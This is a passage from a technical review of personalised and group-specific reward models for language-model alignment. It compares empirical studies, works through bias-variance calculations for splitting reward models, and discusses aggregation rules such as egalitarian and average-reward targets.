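Another result suggests that most preferences are shared. Models trained only on the pairs where annotators disagreed with the global model, without the weighting, predicted just 47% of a country's ordinary test pairs. If those disagreements mostly reflected national taste, training on them should have helped. But the filter also keeps disagreements caused by annotators' mistakes.

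### Gains from simulated and returning users

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that personal rewards beat a single reward model by 10–15% in separating preferred from rejected responses, even with fewer than ten answers from a new user. However, most of the users were simulated. For one dataset, the researchers made 84 users by giving each of them two traits, such as liking concise or formal answers, and had a language model choose for them. A shared model was bound to do badly on these users because they were designed to disagree. Another dataset, PRISM, had too few shared items for the method, so the researchers used a language model to add choices, giving 50 per prompt.

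The paper also reports a test with 28 volunteers. The method learned each volunteer's preferences from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between a default answer from GPT-4o and a version adapted to them. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time, with a confidence interval of 57% to 77%. But if most volunteers liked more detailed answers, for example, they might also have preferred a version that gave everyone the same extra detail. Showing volunteers some answers adapted to another volunteer would have shown whether adapting to the individual mattered.

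Kirk and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *PRISM-X*, although they tested fine-tuned language models, not reward models. They trained one model on PRISM choices pooled across all participants and another that also learned an embedding for each participant. The 530 returning participants compared these two with an unadapted model and one given a description of the user in its prompt.

Participants chose the personal model's first response in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%. That corresponds to the personal model winning about 53% of direct comparisons between the two, and the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. After longer conversations, the two models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first, but participants rated the personal model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. The pooled model scored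 4.3 points higher than the unadapted one, so pooled data accounted for about three-quarters of the total improvement.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt tests on simulated users. When GPT-4o read each participant's real conversations and played that participant, it picked their favourite model 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the personal and pooled models in the opposite order from the participants.

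### Better-calibrated ratings without better choices

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusted a shared reward model to the way each PRISM participant used the rating slider. The predicted rating is

rating = α_j · r + b_j

where r is the shared reward, b_j is how high participant j's ratings are in general, and α_j is how far they spread. The method pulls both numbers toward the population average, more strongly for people with few ratings.

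This reduced the typical error in predicted ratings by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Adjusting only b_j reduced it by 7.46%, and that reduction appeared even when Raj scrambled the rewards. Someone who rates everything 20 points higher than average will still pick the same response from a pair. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without the adjustment, as Raj had proved it must be when α_j is positive.

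Only one of 1,394 participants had a negative α_j, which would mean preferring what the shared model ranks lower. That fits the single-model claim, but the method pulls estimates toward a positive average, so it could hide a small opposed group. Raj also used the adjusted rewards to relabel training pairs and retrain language models, which improved accuracy by 9 to 13 points. The test users were new, so the improvement can't come from knowing their individual tastes.

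### Stable differences that hardly affect predictions

Chen and colleagues found stable personal differences in PRISM in their study of stated priorities, and they also measured how much these differences help prediction. They predicted which first-turn responses each of about 1,300 participants would rate higher in a conversation the model hadn't seen. The baseline was a pooled model that used each response's features, its position on the screen and which model wrote it. They then added personal information, including each participant's stated priorities and feature weights learned from that participant's other conversations.

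The largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points. A stronger pooled model gained 1.11 points.

The findings on length help explain why stable differences between participants add so little. On average, a response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher. This difference was smaller for participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations, but only by 0.8 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked. Most people who wanted shorter answers than average therefore still favoured the longer response, and the shared model predicted their choices correctly.

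### Explaining the conflicting results

| Study | Richer model | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues | Personal rewards on Community Alignment | The same model without its personal part | No gain in accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Pooled model plus personal information | The pooled model | At most +0.13 points of accuracy |
| Kirk and colleagues | Language model with personal embeddings | Language model trained on pooled choices | 31.8% against 28.5% of first choices |
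| Raj | Personal use of the rating scale | One scale for everyone | 8.58% less rating error, same accuracy on pairs |
| Oh and colleagues | Country models with filtering and weighting | Country models without them | +1.3 points of accuracy on average after tuning |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | Answers adapted to each volunteer | Default GPT-4o answers | Volunteers chose them 67% of the time |

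The studies disagree mostly because they use different baselines. Those that change little except the personal information find small or no gains in predicting people's choices or in producing responses people choose. The larger gains come from comparisons that also change the training method, involve simulated users, or measure how people use a rating scale.

Short histories may explain part of the null results. In the example where weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.5, each choice adds about 0.2 units of information about a person's weight, so an estimate from n choices has a variance of about 5/n. The best estimate combines the person's own data with the population average, giving their own data a share of 0.25/(0.25 + 5/n). That share is 43% for 15 choices and 69% for 45 choices, which is roughly the number that the median annotator in the Community Alignment experiment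 contributed to training. Such histories should be enough to learn something about one broad preference, but not about dozens of narrow ones.

Grouping people by country gives each model more data, but it helps only if people within a country have similar preferences. Raj tested six characteristics in PRISM, including age, region and politics. Only gender was significantly related to how high people's ratings were, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. This result is about how people use the scale, so it doesn't rule out national differences in what people want. But it suggests that demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual data when people use the slider differently.

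Poor features could hide preferences in any of these studies. However, Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings, Chen and colleagues used readable features such as length and refusal language, and both found little or no gain. PRISM's models were also told to stay under 50 words, so nobody could show a strong preference for several paragraphs over one sentence. The evidence so far suggests that personal rewards add little on average in these datasets, but it doesn't settle whether they would add more on prompts that divide people more sharply.

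### Designing a fair comparison

A developer should put all of a prompt's comparisons, including those by different annotators, in either the training set or the test set. The three pairs from a best-of-four choice share a winner, so a model trained on two of them can predict the third by remembering the winning text. Whole conversations should preferably stay together too, because later turns repeat earlier text. For country or subgroup models, the people in the test set should also not appear in the training set. Otherwise, with few people per group, the model may learn individuals' habits and appear to have learned the group's.

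The shared model should be as good as the developer can make it, because personal weights can otherwise make up for its weaknesses. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more on controversial topics. If the shared model ignores topic, someone who mostly asked about controversial topics will seem to have an unusually strong preference for long answers. Giving that person a larger weight on length will then improve predictions even if everyone has the same taste.

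For the same reason, a wrong-person control should use the reward of someone who asked about similar topics and made about as many choices. Suppose annotators' own rewards predict 66% of their choices, matched people's rewards predict 62% and the shared model predicts 67%. Then the annotators differ, but their histories are too short for personal models to predict better than the shared one.

Planted preferences should be about as strong as the real ones the developer hopes to find. Suppose a tenth of the prompts ask for advice. The developer can rewrite the choices on these prompts so that half the annotators always choose the shorter response and the other half the longer one. Knowing each annotator's group could then raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The developer can weaken the planted preference step by step to find the smallest difference the method can detect with the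 same people, prompts and number of choices.

Reward models can still use some shortcuts despite all of these precautions. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of users and examined which pairs each one predicted correctly. In PRISM, this depended most on which language model had written a response. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of popular language models, and their accuracy on new pairs fell most when a response from a usually popular model lost.

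A false subgroup could easily appear when groups of annotators judge different material. Suppose annotators recruited in one wave compare a language model with weaker rivals, and those recruited in another wave compare it with stronger ones. The model's style predicts winning in the first wave and losing in the second, so separate reward models may improve accuracy even if both groups have the same tastes. The developer can test whether a classifier can guess an annotator's group from the prompts and responses, without the choices. If it can, the groups saw different material, and comparing a single reward model with separate ones requires pairs that both groups judged.

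Pairs in which one language model wrote both responses remove this shortcut, but people's choices between such responses are harder to predict. PRISM's later turns contain such pairs, and the feature weights that Chen and colleagues learned from first turns predicted only 54.8% of the choices in them. A test restricted to these pairs would therefore need many more judgments.

The developer should estimate uncertainty by resampling annotators, keeping each person's choices together, and should examine more than the average gain. If individual models are 30 points more accurate for the 1% of annotators whose tastes are opposite to the majority's, and no more accurate for everyone else, the average rises by only 0.3 points. To find such a minority, the developer should check whether the people who benefit on one set of held-out prompts also benefit on another.

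## When separate reward models are worth their cost

A developer who has found a real subgroup still has to decide whether to give it a separate reward model. The pooled model's error for the group is the difference between the group's reward and the pooled one, and more data won't remove it. A separate model avoids this error but learns only from the group's choices, so its estimates are noisier. A small group whose tastes are close to everyone else's may do better with the pooled model.

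### A group with 500 choices

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 50 features, and the developer has 10,000 choices, of which 500 come from one group. We can choose units in which n choices estimate each weight with a variance of 1/n. The expected squared error for the group, over all 50 weights, is then:

- 50/500 = 0.1 for a separate model
- 50/10,000 + d² = 0.005 + d² for the pooled model

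Here d is the distance between the group's true weights and those the pooled model would reach with unlimited data. Separate fitting is worthwhile once d² exceeds 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095.

With standardised features, 0.095 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.62 in log-odds, which would raise the probability of choosing a response from 50% to 65%. A choice between evenly matched responses carries Fisher information of 0.25 about its log-odds, so the squared difference is 0.095 / 0.25 = 0.38, and its square root is 0.62.

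| Choices from the group, out of 10,000 | d² must exceed | Equivalent shift on an evenly split item |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.495 | 50% to 80% |
| 500 | 0.095 | 50% to 65% |
| 2,000 | 0.020 | 50% to 57% |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 50% to 54% |

A significance test can detect differences too small to justify a separate model. Separate weights for the group add 50 parameters, so the likelihood-ratio statistic must exceed 67.5 to be significant at the 5% level. At the break-even distance, it averages 100. If d² is only half the break-even value, the statistic averages 75 and the test detects the difference about two times in three, even though a separate model would be worse for the group. Under the Akaike information criterion, the statistic must exceed twice the number of added parameters, or 100, which is the right threshold for this decision.

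The developer also has to estimate d², and noise inflates the estimate. Even if the group's tastes match everyone else's, the separate and pooled fits will differ by a squared distance of 0.095 on average. The developer should therefore split the model only if the observed squared distance is above about 0.19.

This calculation assumes that choices are independent and equally informative, that the 50 features capture what people care about, and that the developer knows who belongs to the group. If the 500 choices come from only ten people, their individual quirks won't average out, and the separate model will be less accurate than calculated. For a neural reward model, the 50 would have to be an effective number of parameters, which nobody can count directly, so the developer can compare log loss on held-out choices instead. In the example, estimation error adds about 50/(2 × 500) = 0.05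 per choice to the separate model's log loss and 0.0025 to the pooled model's, so a split is justified only if the pooled model's bias adds more than 0.0475 per choice to its log loss for the group.

The calculation also assumes that the developer must choose between the pooled fit and the group's own fit. At the break-even distance, both have an expected squared error of 0.1, but averaging their weights reduces it to about 0.05. A penalty that pulls the group's weights toward the pooled ones has the same effect.

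*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) proves a general version of this trade-off. Its method assigns each person to the cluster whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable. As the number of clusters grows, one term in the bound on the resulting loss rises because each cluster's model has less data, and another falls because people differ less from others in their cluster. These terms correspond to 50/500 and d². But the bound contains unspecified constants and has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters, so a developer can't use it to find the break-even point.

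### What a single reward cannot do

The best-known formal argument for several reward models is from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. It has four steps:

1. The population contains groups with different choice probabilities.
2. A single reward model learns the average of those probabilities, weighted by group size.
3. The learned reward therefore differs from a group's own reward.
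4. A language model trained on the learned reward is worse for that group than one trained on the group's own reward.

For step 3, they prove that the distance between the two sets of reward weights is at least ε(1 − η)/(4D), where η is the group's share of the population and D is the maximum length of a feature vector. ε measures how much farther the group's choice probabilities are from a reference group's than the next-farthest group's are. The bound is largest for small, distinctive groups. But if three groups are all equally far apart, ε is zero and so is the bound, even though all three groups disagree.

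For step 4, the theorem gives a loss proportional to ε(1 − η). The proof outline squares the distance from step 3, which would make the loss proportional to the square of ε(1 − η). Since ε(1 − η) is at most 1, the published bound seems too large, though its direction is right.

Using several reward models to train one language model doesn't remove this loss. If one group wants long answers and the other short ones, no single language model is ideal for both. Chakraborty and colleagues recognise this and add a fairness premise based on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. They train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group currently has the least. This rule moves the loss between groups. To remove the loss, the developer would have to deploy a language model for each group or one that adapts to the user.

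Their experiments, in which GPT-4 played annotators with two sets of preferences, show that a single reward model can fit well on average and still be unfair to the smaller group. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%. Total accuracy, which counts both groups equally, fell from 68.6% to 56.8%. Weighted by the 10-to-1 ratio, it would be 68.9%, so a developer who looked only at average fit would miss the smaller group's low accuracy.

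Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained language models' answers with those of the starting model. On one pair of preferences, the model trained on the 10-to-1 data won 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% of those judged by the minority's. Balancing the data raised the minority's figure to 52% with a single reward model, and the egalitarian method raised it to 60%. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little, but balancing is easy enough to try first.

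### Error that remains unless the group is known

Shen and colleagues' result on irreducible error concerns only fit. Suppose the group that supplies 5% of choices picks response A with probability 0.1, and everyone else picks it with probability 0.9. The best shared prediction is 0.86. Compared with a model that uses group membership, this shared prediction adds 1.46 to the minority's log loss per choice and 0.007 to the majority's, an average of 0.08 across all choices. In the example with 500 choices, a separate model for the minority would be worthwhile if more than about 3% of items were like this.

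The published lower bound supports this less firmly than it appears to. It averages each group's choice probability over pairs of responses before measuring how much the groups differ. If both responses are independent draws from the same language model, every group picks the first one half the time on average, so the measured difference is zero however strongly the groups disagree. An earlier line of the proof avoids this problem by comparing the groups' probabilities with the shared prediction separately for each pair.

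More importantly, the comparison assumes that the alternative predictor knows which group made each choice. Without that knowledge, a mixture of two reward models also has to predict 0.86. The benefit therefore depends on how well the developer can identify users' groups. If the developer guesses correctly for 80% of users in both groups, accuracy on these items falls from 86% to 74% overall but rises from 10% to 74% for the minority. Average accuracy improves only if more than 95% of the guesses are right. The developer could reduce the harm to the majority by switching models only when there is strong evidence of a user's group.

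Shen and colleagues' system, MiCRo, learns to choose a reward based on a written description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigour or humour. On RPR, a dataset built around such criteria, it predicted 82% of choices, compared with 66% for a single reward model. When both were trained on other datasets and tested on RPR, the gain was only 1 to 4 points. The single model didn't receive the criterion, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using several rewards and how much from knowing what the user asked for. A single reward model with the criterion in its prompt would be a fairer baseline.

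### Sharing most of the model

Groups that disagree about some qualities usually agree about others, so they can share most of a reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies LoRe's low-rank formula to groups instead of individuals. Its model has a shared layer for the components and a separate output for each group's weights. The method requires the developer to know which group each person belongs to.

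Suppose five components are enough in the earlier example. The group then needs only five weights of its own, and estimating them from its 500 choices adds 5/500 = 0.01 to the squared error. The shared layer has 50 × 5 = 250 weights, and estimating them from all 10,000 choices adds roughly 250/10,000 = 0.025. The total of 0.035 is about a third of the separate model's error.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound in which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. As stated, this seems too strong, because a group that contributed no choices would still get an accurate reward. Park and colleagues' bound for a similar model is more plausible. Its term for the shared components shrinks as the total number of choices grows, while its term for each person's weights depends on that person's own choices. The bound also requires people's weights to be diverse enough to reveal every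 component. This is doubtful when only a small minority cares about some quality, which is when a developer most needs help from shared data.

In their first experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-2 continue film reviews. A simulated majority wanted short reviews, and a minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. Both the shared-layer method and the one with separate reward models trained GPT-2 for the worst-off group. When 1% of the data came from the minority, the minority's average score was 0.687 with the shared layer and 0.590 with separate reward models. Training on the true rewards gave 0.808. With a 20% minority, the scores were 0.725 with the shared layer and 0.673 with separate models.

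A second experiment used school mathematics problems. Both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief ones and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations:

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score, shared layer | Minority's score, separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.310 | 0.239 |
| 5% | 0.288 | 0.137 |
| 10% | 0.293 | 0.194 |
| 15% | 0.277 | 0.317 |
| 20% | 0.270 | 0.296 |

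Separate models outperform the shared layer once the minority is large enough, as the bias-variance calculation predicts. But the exact crossover is unreliable, because the separate models did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and the shared layer did worse as the minority grew. The comparisons also don't include a single pooled reward model, so they can't show whether modelling the groups was worthwhile at all.

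### One model with a defined target

A developer who keeps one reward model can still choose what it should estimate. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the population's average reward as the target and shows that the standard fitting method can miss it. That method gives less weight to people with strong preferences, because a choice probability can't exceed 1 however strongly someone feels.

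Suppose everyone gives warmth a weight of 1, while half the population gives length a weight of 5 and the other half gives it −3, so both qualities have an average weight of 1. When two responses differ only by one unit of warmth, people choose the warmer one 73% of the time. When they differ only by one unit of length, people choose the longer one 52% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to both kinds of pairs gives length a weight of only about 0.08. If a response is one unit longer but half a unit less warm than the alternative, its average reward is 0.5 higher, but the fitted model predicts that people will choose it only 40% of the time. They actually choose it 50.9% of the time.

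The Sign Estimator fits a reward that ranks the majority's choice first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of each majority. In this example, it would learn to favour the longer response. Aouad and colleagues prove that the method recovers the average reward's ordering if people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around that average.

The Sign Estimator depends on the symmetry assumption. In the paper's opening example, 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the reward gaps are 1 and −4, the average is −0.5, but people choose the first option 52% of the time. The standard fit and the Sign Estimator both pick the wrong option because they follow that majority. The Sign Estimator also needs a lot of data when majorities are narrow. Putting the long-but-cooler pair's 50.9% majority two standard errors above 50% would take about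 12,000 choices on that pair. Halving the estimator's error bound generally takes about eight times as much data, rather than the usual four.

Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from summaries of real people's survey answers. The angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the Sign Estimator. The standard fit put about 13% of response pairs in the wrong order, compared with under 8% for the Sign Estimator. A mixture with two groups also beat the standard fit, but mixtures with three or five groups did worse than the one with two. The mixtures had only five choices per person to sort people by, so longer histories might have helped. According to a 2026 summary of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences more accurately than the standard one on real human feedback.

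### Whose preferences count, and how much

These experiments measure how well a method reaches its target, but the developer has to choose the target. Suppose nine-tenths of people give a response a reward of 1 and the rest give it −3, while everyone gives a compromise response 0.2. The first response has the higher average, at 0.6, but the compromise is better for the worst-off group. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules between these two extremes:

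(1/α) · ln(average of e^(αr))

The rule becomes the ordinary average as α approaches zero, and only the lowest reward matters as α becomes very negative. At α = −1, the divisive response scores −0.85 and the compromise scores higher. More preference data would make the rewards more precise, but the developer would still have to choose α.

Comparing groups also requires a common zero, which choices don't provide. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can therefore change which group is worst-off. Aouad and colleagues assume there is an option that everyone values at zero. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the starting model's answers, though a different group might then be the worst-off.

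An average reward has a similar problem with scale. An annotator with β = 3 counts 12 times as much as one with β = 0.25. That is reasonable if β reflects how much people care, but if it reflects how carefully they read, the average gives careful readers extra influence even though their preferences matter no more than anyone else's. In that case, the standard fit's tendency to discount decisive people may be an advantage.

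The developer must also decide which disagreements justify a separate reward model. Annotators who consistently prefer confident but false answers can form as clear a statistical group as those who prefer short answers. An egalitarian rule would protect both groups equally unless the developer excludes the first on other grounds.

Annotators may also change their answers once they know how their answers will be used. If strong preferences carry extra weight, annotators have a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues designed charges that make honest reporting each annotator's best strategy, but their scheme requires annotators to give probabilities over several responses, which most preference datasets don't collect.
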